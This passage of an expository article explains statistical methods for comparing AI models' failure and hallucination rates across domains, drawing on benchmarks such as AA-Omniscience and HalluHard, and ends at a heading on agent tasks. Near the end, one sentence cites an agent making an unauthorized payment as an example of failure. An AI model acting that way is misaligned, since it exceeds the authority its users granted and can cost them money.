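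A difference can remain significant after corrections of this kind and still be too small to matter. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with questions labeled by subject and skill. It compared four ways of choosing test questions, two of which copied the mix of subjects in well-known tests. For each method, the researchers drew 100 tests of 1,000 questions and ranked 15 models on them. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 53.3% of the comparisons between methods showed a significant change in a model's ranks on the English questions. But simulated tests are easy to run, and with enough of them even a tiny shift would become significant. The average range in a model's accuracy across the four methods, 3.39 percentage points, is more informative because it measures the size of the difference.

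The worst domain's measured failure rate also tends to overstate its true rate. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of exactly 10% in each of 20 domains, and a tester tries 200 items in each. The standard error of each measured rate is 2.1 percentage points. The highest of 20 such measurements is typically almost two standard errors above the true rate, so the worst domain will appear to have a failure rate of about 14%, and the best about 6%. If the tester retests the worst domain on new items, its measured rate will usually fall toward 10% even though the model hasn't changed.

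A's 19% failure rate in tax cannot be explained this way. In the other three domains together, A failed on 42 of 600 items, or 7%. The 12-point difference is 4.9 standard errors, for a p-value of about one in a million. Multiplying by four, to correct for tax being the worst of four domains, raises it only to about four in a million. The 19% may still be somewhat too high, and the simplest check would be a second sample of tax items.

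### How far apart the true rates are

Once it is clear that A's rates differ, the more useful quantity is the *between-domain spread*, the standard deviation of the true rates across domains. The measured rates vary more than the true ones because they also contain sampling noise. This noise is independent of the true rates, so the variances add, and subtracting the sampling variance from the variance of the measured rates gives the variance of the true rates.

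A's measured rates are 5%, 7%, 9% and 19%, which average 10%. Their deviations from the average are −5, −3, −1 and 9 points. The squares add up to 116, and dividing by 3 (one less than the number of domains) gives an observed variance of 38.7. The sampling variance in each domain is f(1 − f)/200, which is 2.4, 3.3, 4.1 and 7.7 in squared percentage points, or 4.4 on average. The estimated variance of the true rates is 38.7 − 4.4 = 34.3, so the between-domain spread is √34.3, or about 5.9 points. Sampling noise accounts for about a ninth of the variation in A's measured rates.

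For B, the observed variance is 0.8 and the average sampling variance is 4.5, so the difference is negative. A variance can't be negative, so the usual practice is to report a spread of zero, which means only that the data show no sign of a spread. B's true spread could still be as large as about 2.7 points, based on a rough 95% interval that assumes domain rates follow a normal curve. The same calculation for A gives 2.8 to 23 points, so four domains are enough to show that A's rates vary but not to measure the spread precisely.

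### A multilevel model of failures

The calculations so far treat one or two models at a time. A *multilevel logistic model* analyzes all the models, domains and items together. For model m and item i in domain d, it sets the log-odds of failure equal to

ln(p/(1 − p)) = μ + α(m) + δ(d) + γ(m,d) + ι(i)

Here μ is the average log-odds, α is how much more or less the model fails than average, and δ is how hard the domain is for all models. The *model-by-domain* term γ is the interaction, and ι is how hard the item is compared with others in its domain. The analyst usually assumes that each group of terms comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and estimates its variance. Each variance describes a different kind of variation:

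| Variance of | What a large value means |
|---|---|
| α (model) | Some models fail more than others across the board |
| δ (domain) | Some domains are harder for every model |
| γ (model-by-domain) | Particular models are unusually weak or strong in particular domains |
| ι (item) | Some items are much harder than others in the same domain |

If each model's failure rate is the same in every domain, both δ and γ have zero variance. If the gap between any two models is the same in every domain, γ has zero variance but δ may not. A large δ with a small γ describes models like C and D from the first section.

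A rough version of this calculation for A and B, which ignores item difficulty and subtracts sampling variance as before, gives a standard deviation of about 0.38 for γ and a variance of about zero for δ. Nearly all of the variation between domains therefore comes from how particular models perform in particular domains, which agrees with the earlier observation that tax looks hard only because A fails there. With only two models and four domains, these numbers illustrate the method more than they provide reliable estimates.

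Estimating item difficulty requires several models to try the same items, or one model to try each item several times. Even when the model, domain and item are known, an attempt can succeed or fail by chance. On the log-odds scale, this chance variation has a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. If the only other source of variation is a term with variance σ², that term accounts for σ²/(σ² + 3.29) of the total variance.

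Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, fitted a model of this kind to human and AI reviewers' criticisms of 82 scientific papers, using experts' judgments of whether each criticism was correct. The model grouped criticisms by the paper under review instead of by domain. Differences between papers accounted for 25% of the variance in correctness, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.06 by the formula above. On a typical paper, 5.4% of the top-rated human reviewer's criticisms were wrong. The model implies a rate of about 14% on a paper one standard deviation harder and about 2% on a paper one standard deviation easier. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the rate on a typical paper was 9.8%.

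The equation that Kim and colleagues used has no interaction term, so it assumes that the log-odds gap between any two reviewers is the same on every paper. Its results therefore cannot be evidence that the gap is constant, because a model without an interaction term produces a single gap even for data like A's and B's.

Analysts also have to decide which terms to treat as *random* (draws from a larger population) and which as *fixed* (of interest in themselves). *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats items as random, so that its conclusions extend to other items the tester might have drawn. It treats models as fixed because evaluators usually choose them deliberately. Domains can be treated as either. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) treats them as fixed and adds a model-by-domain interaction,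 which suits a comparison of the tested domains. To predict the failure rate in a new domain, analysts have to treat domains as random and assume that the tested domains resemble the new one about as much as they resemble each other.

This equation is one of a family of methods called *generalized linear mixed models*, which NIST describes as one promising approach to analyzing AI evaluations. In its 2026 report, NIST applied them to results from 22 models on three benchmarks. The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages, but their intervals were narrower because the method makes more assumptions about the data. The report also compared two groups of reasoning tasks, word problems about small tables and judgments of whether arguments are logically valid. A set of models averaged about 83% on each. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when they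 repeated a question, but their performance varied more between questions than it did on the logic tasks. A second try would therefore be more useful on the logic tasks, even though the average failure rate was about 17% in both domains.

On a benchmark of difficult science questions, NIST found that chemistry was harder for the 22 models than physics or biology. This is a main effect of domain, so it does not show whether some models were unusually bad at chemistry. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. A tester predicting failure rates from known features of a domain should therefore not assume that models fail on the questions people consider hard.

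### Partial pooling

A multilevel model also changes the estimate for each domain. A tester could estimate A's failure rate in tax from tax items only, or assume that all domains are alike and use the overall average. *Partial pooling* is a compromise between the two. On the log-odds scale, the estimate for a domain is approximately

w × (the domain's own log-odds) + (1 − w) × (the average log-odds)

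where w = τ²/(τ² + s²), τ² is the variance of the true log-odds between domains and s² is the domain's sampling variance. A domain's own results get more weight when the domain has more data, or when domains really do differ a lot.

A's log-odds of failure average −2.32, and subtracting sampling variance on this scale gives τ² = 0.337, so τ = 0.58. In tax, s² = 0.032 and w = 0.91, so the estimate falls only from 19% to 17.8%. In geography, where A had 10 failures, w is 0.76 and the estimate rises from 5% to almost 6%. Measured rates tend to exaggerate how far the best and worst domains are from the average, and these adjustments counteract that. They matter most when some domains have little data, because a domain with 10 items can easily have a measured rate of 0% or 30% by chance.

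Luettgau and colleagues argue that estimating all domains in one hierarchical model removes the need for a separate correction for multiple comparisons. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which studies when evaluators can end a test early, applies the same idea by pooling several test conditions in a hierarchical model. Pooling is reasonable if the domains' failure rates resemble draws from one distribution and the model estimates their spread well. If either assumption fails, partial pooling can hide a domain with a truly high failure rate.

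Suppose the tester adds a fifth domain with 20 items, and A fails 8 of them (40%). With τ still at 0.58, the partially pooled estimate is about 24%. If A was unlucky, 24% is probably closer to the truth. But if the true failure rate is 40%, the estimate is about 16 percentage points too low. With 80 failures in 200 items, the estimate would be 37%, so the tester can reduce this error by collecting more data in any domain that looks bad. Partial pooling reduces the average error across all domains, which is a poor goal when one dangerous domain matters more than many ordinary ones. A tester looking for such a domain should also report its unpooled rate and interval.

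The effect can be much stronger if the analyst assumes in advance that domains are similar. A Bayesian analysis needs a *prior*, a distribution of the values considered plausible before seeing the data. Several worked examples in HiBayES use a prior for the between-domain spread that gives only about a 5% chance to values above 0.2 on the log-odds scale. A's estimated spread is 0.58. If the spread were fixed at 0.1, the estimate for the fifth domain would fall from 40% to just under 10%. HiBayES doesn't fix the spread, so data from many domains would outweigh the prior, but data from two or four small domains might not. Anyone who uses the framework to study stability should try wider priors and check whether the answer changes.

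### What HiBayES found in real tests

In the first worked example, Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. It failed on 53% of the coding items (95% interval 51% to 56%) and 16% of the reasoning items (15% to 17%). Pooling all the items gives a failure rate of about 22%, which is close to the reasoning rate only because there were over five times as many reasoning items. The HiBayES estimate of the overall failure rate is about a third, midway between the two domains. There was enough data that the prior had little effect on either domain's estimate.

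Luettgau and colleagues then compared the same model with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, two in each domain. GPT-4o did better on DS-1000, a test of data-science programming, succeeding on 47–53% of items against 34–40%, and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, with 80–83% against 75–78%. The conventional t-statistics for these differences were similar, at 6.02 and 5.18. The difference was much smaller on BoolQ, at about 0.30 on the log-odds scale compared with 0.53 on DS-1000, but BoolQ had more than three times as many items. Because a test statistic depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data, comparing test statistics across domains reveals little about whether a gap is stable.

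The equation for this example gives each model its own domain terms, drawn separately from the other model's, and omits the shared term for domain difficulty used in the equation above. The estimated variance between domains therefore combines domain difficulty with the interaction between model and domain. That variance is enough to describe how much one model's failure rate varies, but an analyst who wants to know whether models keep the same order or the same gap across domains would need to add a shared domain term.

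The third example covers agents on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks that require tools such as web search. Four models made 11,650 attempts in total. On most tasks, nearly all attempts succeeded or nearly all failed. A *beta-binomial* model, in which each task has its own success rate, predicted these results better than a model without that variation. Luettgau and colleagues therefore recommend the beta-binomial model for agent tests.

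### Predicting the rate in a fifth domain

A range for A's failure rate in an untested domain requires a *prediction interval*, which includes the spread between domains as well as the uncertainty about the average. None of the intervals so far gives such a range. The Wilson interval for A's pooled rate, 8.1% to 12.3%, describes only the uncertainty about the average over one fixed mix of domains, and A's rates in geography, medicine and tax all fall outside it.

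On the log-odds scale, with k tested domains, an approximate 95% prediction interval is

average ± t × √(τ² + v/k)

Here τ² is the variance of the true log-odds and v is the observed variance, which includes sampling noise. Dividing v by k, the number of domains, gives the uncertainty about the average. The multiplier t replaces the usual 1.96 because the variance is estimated from only a few domains. With four domains, there are k − 1 = 3 degrees of freedom and t is 3.18.

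A's log-odds are −2.94, −2.59, −2.31 and −1.45, with an average of −2.32 and an observed variance of 0.406. Subtracting the average sampling variance of 0.069 leaves τ² = 0.337. The interval is then −2.32 ± 3.18 × √(0.337 + 0.406/4), or −2.32 ± 2.11, which runs from −4.43 to −0.22. These limits convert back to failure rates of 1.2% and 45%. After 800 attempts in four domains, the tester can say only that A's failure rate in a similar fifth domain is probably within that range. A more cautious convention with 2 degrees of freedom would raise the upper limit to 63%.

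For B, whose estimated spread is zero, the same formula gives about 8.6% to 11.5%. This interval is too narrow because the formula treats the spread as known to be zero, when it might be almost 3 points. A Bayesian model avoids this by averaging over all plausible values of the spread, but with only four domains the result depends heavily on the prior.

Testing more items in the same four domains would barely narrow A's interval. The following figures assume that A's average and estimated spread stay the same.

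| Domains | Items per domain | 95% prediction interval for a new domain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 1.2% to 45% |
| 4 | unlimited | 1.2% to 44% |
| 10 | 80 | 2.3% to 29% |
| 20 | 40 | 2.7% to 26% |
| unlimited | any number | 3.0% to 23% |

Adding items to each domain reduces only the sampling noise, which was already a small part of the total. Most of the uncertainty comes from the real differences between domains and from having only four domains to estimate the size of those differences. With 20 domains, the multiplier falls from 3.18 to 2.09 and the average becomes more certain. The same 800 attempts then give a much narrower interval, even though 40 items per domain would be far too few to measure any one domain well. The last row shows the narrowest interval possible without information about what makes a domain hard, because it includes only the real spread between domains.

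### When a pooled comparison reverses

Pooling domains can hide variation. More seriously, it can make the better model look worse when the two models have been tried on different mixes of domains. For example, model C from the first section fails less than model D in every domain, but C's pooled failure rate could still be higher if a company sends most of its hard requests to C and most of its easy ones to D.

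| | C fails | D fails |
|---|---|---|
| Easy domain | 2 of 200 (1%) | 29 of 1,000 (2.9%) |
| Hard domain | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| All requests | 502 of 1,200 (41.8%) | 179 of 1,200 (14.9%) |

C's pooled failure rate is almost three times D's, even though C fails less often in both domains. This is *Simpson's paradox*, which *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) defines as an association that reverses or disappears within subgroups. Collecting more requests in the same proportions would make the wrong conclusion more statistically significant. Comparing the models within each domain solves the problem, as does giving the domains the same weights for both models. With the two domains weighted equally, C fails 25.5% of the time and D 39%. A multilevel model with a domain term also recovers the correct order, since D's log-odds of failure are 1.10 higher than C's in both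 domains.

The full reversal is impossible if both models attempt the same items, because a model that fails less in every domain must then fail less overall. But if each model is better in some domains, as with A and B, their order can still depend on the mix of domains. For example, *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* found that 29.5% of pairs among BenchHub's 15 models changed order between science questions and questions about art and sports. Some of those changes may be noise between models with nearly equal scores.

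In two other studies, overall rankings hardly changed when the mix of questions did. In *LivingArena* (2026), models test each other with questions and can normally choose the domain. When the researchers instead assigned six domains and weighted them equally, no model moved by more than one place, although rankings within individual domains varied substantially. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) rescored models using only items that did not unusually favor particular model families. This reversed only 2.5% to 4.2% of comparisons between models from different families, and on most benchmarks the extra reversals were concentrated among models with nearly equal scores.

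An average can also show no change when failure rates have changed in some domains. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a model to reduce one kind of social bias made other kinds worse. The combined results showed no such effect, but separating ambiguous questions from clear ones showed that bias had become significantly worse on the ambiguous questions about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

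## How error rates vary by domain when models answer factual questions

A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Two recent benchmarks measure hallucinations in several domains. In AA-Omniscience, models answer short questions from memory. In HalluHard, they write long answers with citations, and a judge checks whether the sources support the answers. Both benchmarks have a "hallucination rate", but they count different failures and divide them by different totals.

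### Short answers from memory

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 questions for Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. An agent that uses OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed any that were ambiguous or too easy. Each question has one short answer, such as a name, date or number.

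The models had no search engine or other tools, and were instructed that admitting they don't know an answer is better than getting it wrong. Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the answers into four groups. It was chosen because its grades matched human grades more closely than those of three other candidates. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

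With c correct answers, p partially correct, i incorrect and a not attempted, the three main measures are:

accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give the right one, so its denominator excludes correct answers. Multiplying it by the share of questions the model did not get right gives the share of all questions it answered wrongly. The choice of denominator matters a great deal for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model.

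| | Claude 4.5 Haiku | GPT-5 (high) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16% | 39% |
| Hallucination rate | 26% | 81% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 22% | 49% |
| Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong answers | 58% | 56% |
| Omniscience Index | −6 | −10 |

The first two rows are from Jackson and colleagues, and the others follow from them. GPT-5's hallucination rate is about three times Haiku's, but GPT-5 gives only a little over twice as many wrong answers. Leaving out partially correct answers, the two models are about equally likely to be wrong when they answer. Haiku avoids errors mostly by declining to answer, so it also gives fewer than half as many right answers as GPT-5. The exact figures are slightly uncertain because the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives Haiku's hallucination rate as both 28% and 26%.

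Haiku's lead over GPT-5 also depends on how heavily the index penalizes errors. Jackson and colleagues subtract a full point for each wrong answer, but they suggest that a future version could subtract half a point. Haiku would then score about 5 and GPT-5 about 14. GPT-5 scores higher whenever the penalty is below roughly 0.83 points. With the full penalty, a model that refused every question would score 0 and rank fourth of the 36.

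Whether a failure rate looks stable across domains can also depend on the denominator. Suppose a model knows 80% of the answers in geography and 20% in tax. In both domains, it guesses wrongly on half of the questions it can't answer and declines the rest, so its hallucination rate is 50% in each. But it gives wrong answers to 10% of all geography questions and 40% of all tax questions. Of the answers it does give, 11% are wrong in geography and 67% in tax. A constant hallucination rate would show that the model's tendency to guess carries over between domains, but a user who wants to know how many wrong answers to expect would also need its accuracy in each one.

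### Which model leads in which domain

Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest overall index, 4.8, and led in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. The order also changed further down the list. Grok 4 Fast, for example, ranked 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues conclude that users who need a model for its knowledge should choose one by domain rather than by overall score.

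These results concern stability in the *same order* sense. They provide little evidence about the *same level* sense, because the chart of domain results colors each model's score relative to the best and worst scores in that domain. The law and health columns could look the same even if law were much harder for every model.

The changes in order may also be partly noise. Domains average 1,000 questions each, and with that many questions, a model with Claude 4.1 Opus's mix of right and wrong answers would have a standard error of about 2.6 points on the index. The three models that led at least one domain were less than 5 points apart overall, so different ones could easily come first in different domains by chance. Jackson and colleagues ran the test ten times for some models and found that their overall scores barely changed, but those runs used the same questions, so they don't measure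 how the ranking would change with another sample of law or health questions.

The best scores have improved a lot since 2025. At launch, the highest accuracy was 39% and the lowest hallucination rate was 26%. A later Artificial Analysis leaderboard listed GPT-5.5 with 57% accuracy and a version of Grok 4.20 with a 17% hallucination rate. In October 2026, the company replaced the test with version 1.1. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, this version has 3,000 questions and a new grader, and its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

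In the new version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score (the new name for the index), at 54. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, which together with its net score implies that it answers about 59% of questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score implies that it answers about 22% wrongly. That is more than four times Gemini 4 Carbon's share of wrong answers, although their net scores differ by only 8 points.

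Artificial Analysis also compared scores on the public and private questions in version 1.1. Across 86 models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points. A model's overall score on this test therefore predicts its score on other questions written the same way. Both sets cover all six domains, so the comparison doesn't show whether a score in one domain predicts the score in another.

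### Long answers with citations

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations about law, academic research, medicine and programming. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, 200 in programming and 250 in each of the other domains. After the model answers the opening question, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The instructions require citations for factual claims.

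In law, research and medicine, a language model extracts individual claims from each answer, and a judge looks for the cited source on the web and reads it. A *reference failure* means the judge can't find the source or its details don't match the citation. A *content failure* means the source does not fully support the claim. A claim with either failure counts as a hallucination, so the hallucination rate in these three domains is the share of checked claims that fail. In programming, where answers seldom have citations, the judge looks for software packages, functions or options that do not exist, and one such error makes the whole response a failure.

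Fan and colleagues checked claims from 100 conversations in each of the first three domains and every response from 200 conversations in programming. These are the failure rates for some of the 17 configurations they tested:

| | Law (claims) | Research (claims) | Medicine (claims) | Programming (responses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 | 52.8% | 91.1% | 92.8% | 50.3% |
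| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% |

Without web search, all 15 configurations failed more often in research and medicine than in law. Sampling noise can't explain these differences. Each conversation supplies up to 15 claims, which may resemble one another, but even if the intraclass correlation were 0.2, 1,500 claims would be equivalent to about 395 independent ones, and the standard error would be about 2.5 percentage points. Opus 4.5's failure rates in law and research are 39 points apart.

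The programming column is hard to compare with the others because it counts failed responses, while they count failed claims. If 44.8% of claims fail and a response contains five independent claims, about 95% of responses contain at least one failure. Conversely, if 25.7% of responses fail and each contains five items that can fail independently, about 6% of items fail. The difference between law and programming for Opus 4.5 could be much larger in a common unit than it appears in the table. Each model's overall average, such as 60.0% for Opus 4.5 without search, mixes the two units.

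Comparing models within one column avoids this problem. GPT-5-nano's failure rate is 45 percentage points higher than Opus 4.5's in programming but only 10 points higher in medicine. The gap varies much less on the log-odds scale, where it is 1.4 in law, 1.8 in research, 1.2 in medicine and 2.0 in programming.

The gap between DeepSeek-Reasoner and Opus 4.5 depends more clearly on the domain. DeepSeek-Reasoner's odds of failure are about 1.5 times Opus 4.5's in law and 8.5 times in programming. The two strongest models also switch order between these domains. GPT-5.2-thinking's failure rate is 11 percentage points lower than Opus 4.5's in law but 6 points higher in programming.

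Within programming, how much failure rates vary by language depends on the model. DeepSeek-Chat failed on 48.7% of responses about Python and 82.7% of those about Elixir, a much less common language. GPT-5.2-thinking's rates were between 29.3% and 35.0% in all four languages that Fan and colleagues tested. With 150 responses per language, chance could produce a range like that even if the true rates were equal.

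Failure rates also changed over the course of a conversation, rising in law, research and medicine but falling in programming. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their earlier mistakes, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer reappeared later. Rates apparently fell in programming because conversations began with broad requests and moved on to narrow ones, such as fixing a single function. For most models, comparing only first answers would therefore show a smaller difference between programming and the other domains.

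Fan and colleagues checked the judge against two human annotators on more than 120 claims from ten research answers. The judge agreed with them on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content decisions. Agreement could be lower in law or medicine, but the judge would have to be wrong very often to produce the differences in the table.

HalluHard's error rates can also include true claims, because it counts claims that the cited source doesn't support. Many of the Google overviews that Oumi checked were likewise accurate but not supported by their cited sources.

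### How web search changes the differences

Web search made Opus 4.5's failure rate much more stable across domains. The standard deviation of its rates in law, research and medicine fell from about 23 percentage points without search to about 2 with it, and the remaining differences are small enough to be sampling noise. GPT-5.2-thinking's standard deviation fell less, from 24 points to 9. The stability of a model's failure rate across domains can therefore depend on whether the user turns on web search.

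Search helped most in the domains with the highest failure rates. Opus 4.5's rate fell by 54 points in research and 56 points in medicine, but by only 12 points in law. GPT-5.2-thinking's rate in law rose by about 2 points, which is within the likely noise. An estimate of the benefit of search based on medicine would therefore be much too high for law.

In the research domain, Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately.

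| Research questions | Reference failures | Content failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Search removed most of the reference failures for both models. Content failures remained common, especially for GPT-5.2-thinking. With search, at least 45% of its claims (the difference between its two failure rates) had a correct reference to a source that did not fully support them. A user who only checked that the cited papers exist would miss all of these failures.

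Fan and colleagues found that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results. They also found that Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT cited more research papers, which probably explains part of the difference in content failures. If so, Opus 4.5's lower failure rate may partly come from citing sources that are easier to read, and a lawyer or scientist who needs primary sources might benefit less from it.

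The reasoning setting had a large effect on GPT-5.2's failure rate and almost none on Opus 4.5's. In law, GPT-5.2's failure rate without search was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% from low to high effort. For GPT-5.2, changing the reasoning setting could therefore affect the failure rate more than many changes of subject would.

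### Is law ten times worse than medicine?

Reported error rates are about 1.5% for medical summaries and 17–33% for legal research tools. People often cite these figures to claim that error rates differ tenfold between domains, and taken at face value they would make law 11 to 22 times worse than medicine. The legal range is now mainly of historical interest, because it comes from a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues of products older than all the models in HalluHard. Fan and colleagues took 200 of HalluHard's 250 legal questions from that study.

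The comparison changes the task as well as the domain. A model that summarizes a medical document is given the source and fails if it adds anything the source doesn't contain. A legal research tool must first find the relevant cases and rules, then describe them correctly. The systems also differ, because a legal research tool includes a search system and a collection of legal documents that a summarizer doesn't need. A summary of a court judgment might well have a lower error rate than an answer to an open medical question.

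The unit in which failures are counted can account for the whole difference between the medical and legal rates. Suppose that 1.5% of the sentences in medical summaries contain an unsupported statement. If each summary has 20 sentences and the errors are independent, about 26% of summaries (1 − 0.985²⁰) contain at least one error, which is in the middle of the range for legal tools. If errors cluster in the same summaries, the figure would be lower but could still be many times 1.5%.

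HalluHard allows a fairer comparison, because the same models answer the law and medicine questions and the judge counts claims in both domains. It gives the opposite result. Without search, every configuration failed more often in medicine than in law, and GPT-5.2-thinking failed more than twice as often there. With search, Opus 4.5 failed slightly more in law. Across all 17 configurations, the failure rate in law was between 0.45 and 1.13 times the rate in medicine.

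This comparison removes the support for the claim that error rates are ten times higher in law than in medicine. It doesn't show that law is generally easier, because the questions come from different kinds of material. Many of the legal questions are about rules, changes in the law or bar exams, while the medical ones ask for detailed knowledge of published guidelines.

Error rates can differ more than tenfold between tests. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models can have a hallucination rate of only about 1% on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics, even without web search. On HalluHard, GPT-5-thinking's rates without search range from 41% in programming to 87% in research. A writer who compared one domain's rate from LongFact with another's from HalluHard could make almost any subject look dozens of times worse than another.

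### How selecting hard questions changes the comparison

Both benchmarks are difficult by design. Jackson and colleagues tested their questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to make the set hard enough. Fan and colleagues looked for domains with a lot of *niche* information, meaning facts that rarely appear in training data. Hard questions are useful because easy tests no longer separate the best models, but selecting questions by difficulty can erase a real difference between domains or create a false one.

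Suppose a tester has 1,000 candidate questions in geography and 1,000 in tax. The model fails half of the hard questions and none of the easy ones. If 100 geography questions and 400 tax questions are hard, the model fails 5% of the geography questions and 20% of the tax questions. If the tester keeps only the hard questions, both rates become 50%, so the fourfold difference between the domains disappears.

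A filter can also create a difference in error rates between domains if it works better in one than in another. Testers often filter by trying each question on another model and keeping the ones it gets wrong. Suppose that business and law each have 1,000 candidate questions, 200 of them hard, and that the tested model fails 10% in both domains. The filter model is strong in business and gets only the 200 hard questions wrong. It is weak in law, so it gets 300 easy questions wrong as well as the 200 hard ones.

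| | Business | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate questions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tested model's failures | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| Questions that the filter keeps | 200 | 500 |
| Tested model's failures on these | 100 (50%) | 100 (20%) |

After filtering, the tested model appears to fail two and a half times as often in business as in law, but only because the filter model is weak in law. Filtering also unfairly disadvantages the filter model, because the finished test contains only questions it got wrong the first time. It will do worse on that test than on the original candidate questions, and models with similar weaknesses may do worse too.

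The ranking of models is less sensitive to some filters. If the tester removes only questions that every model answers correctly, each model keeps the same number of failures, so their order cannot change. For example, failure rates of 10% and 15% on 1,000 questions become 20% and 30% after the tester removes 500 such questions. Artificial Analysis removed easy questions roughly like these for version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, and it warns that most models score lower because the questions changed, not because the models got worse. If one domain had more of these questions than another, removing them would also have changed the differences between domains.

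In a smaller experiment, Fan and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a domain from the effect of how obscure its questions are. They wrote 350 short questions about art, geography, history, research and science. In art and research, they asked about some real but obscure works and used the same wording to ask about invented ones. Models were more likely to answer wrongly about the obscure works and more likely to decline to answer about the invented ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that models guess about the obscure works because their training data contains a few traces of those works.

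They also report that hallucinations did not seem to depend on the domain. That conclusion is weaker, because each group had only 50 questions. If two groups both have a failure rate near 50%, the 95% interval for the difference between them extends about 20 percentage points in each direction. The experiment gives good reason to match questions for obscurity before comparing domains, but only weak evidence that rates would then be equal.

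### Reports from users

Asking people how their own conversations went is one way around the problem of selected test questions. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that 26 students at a US university used for two weeks to report on their conversations with ChatGPT. The students described what they had wanted, how the conversation went and how satisfied they were. The researchers classified 194 of the conversations by topic and counted a conversation as a failure if the student's comments or rating showed that the goal had not been met. By this definition, about 23% failed.

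AI failed in 12 of 38 conversations about academic research (31.6%) and 18 of 62 about coursework (29.0%). The difference is 2.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from −16 to 21 points. The researchers would have needed about 5,000 conversations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.6 points. The similar rates are therefore no evidence that failure rates in students' conversations are stable.

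Larger differences in the same data are also uncertain. The failure rate was 30.0% for research and coursework together and 21.7% for personal and everyday use, but the 95% interval for that difference includes zero. None of the 16 conversations about careers and work failed, but by the Wilson method that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. These intervals understate the uncertainty because many of the conversations came from the same students. Ojewale and colleagues call their comparisons descriptive, although they also write of a "concentration of failure in academic contexts".

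The number of exchanges predicted failure better than the topic did. Conversations in which the student asked a follow-up question failed 30.0% of the time, compared with 12.0% for the others. That difference is about three standard errors if the conversations are independent. It probably doesn't mean that follow-up questions cause failures, since students often had to continue because the first answer hadn't helped.

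These failure rates also measure something quite different from those in AA-Omniscience and HalluHard. Only 7 of the 45 failures were mainly factual errors, so fewer than 4% of all conversations failed for that reason. The most common problem was that ChatGPT misunderstood the request (15 cases). Students could report only the errors they noticed, and they chose which conversations to submit. One student rated a long conversation 4 out of 5 despite estimating that the answers were inaccurate about 10% of the time.

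## How failure rates vary by domain when agents carry out tasks

An agent can fail without saying anything false, for example by making an unauthorized payment. As with legal research tools and medical summaries, comparing such failures between domains is misleading if the tests also differ. Studies that test the same systems in several domains under one protocol remove most of this problem, but not all of it, because the domains can still contain different kinds of task.

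### Twenty models in five domains

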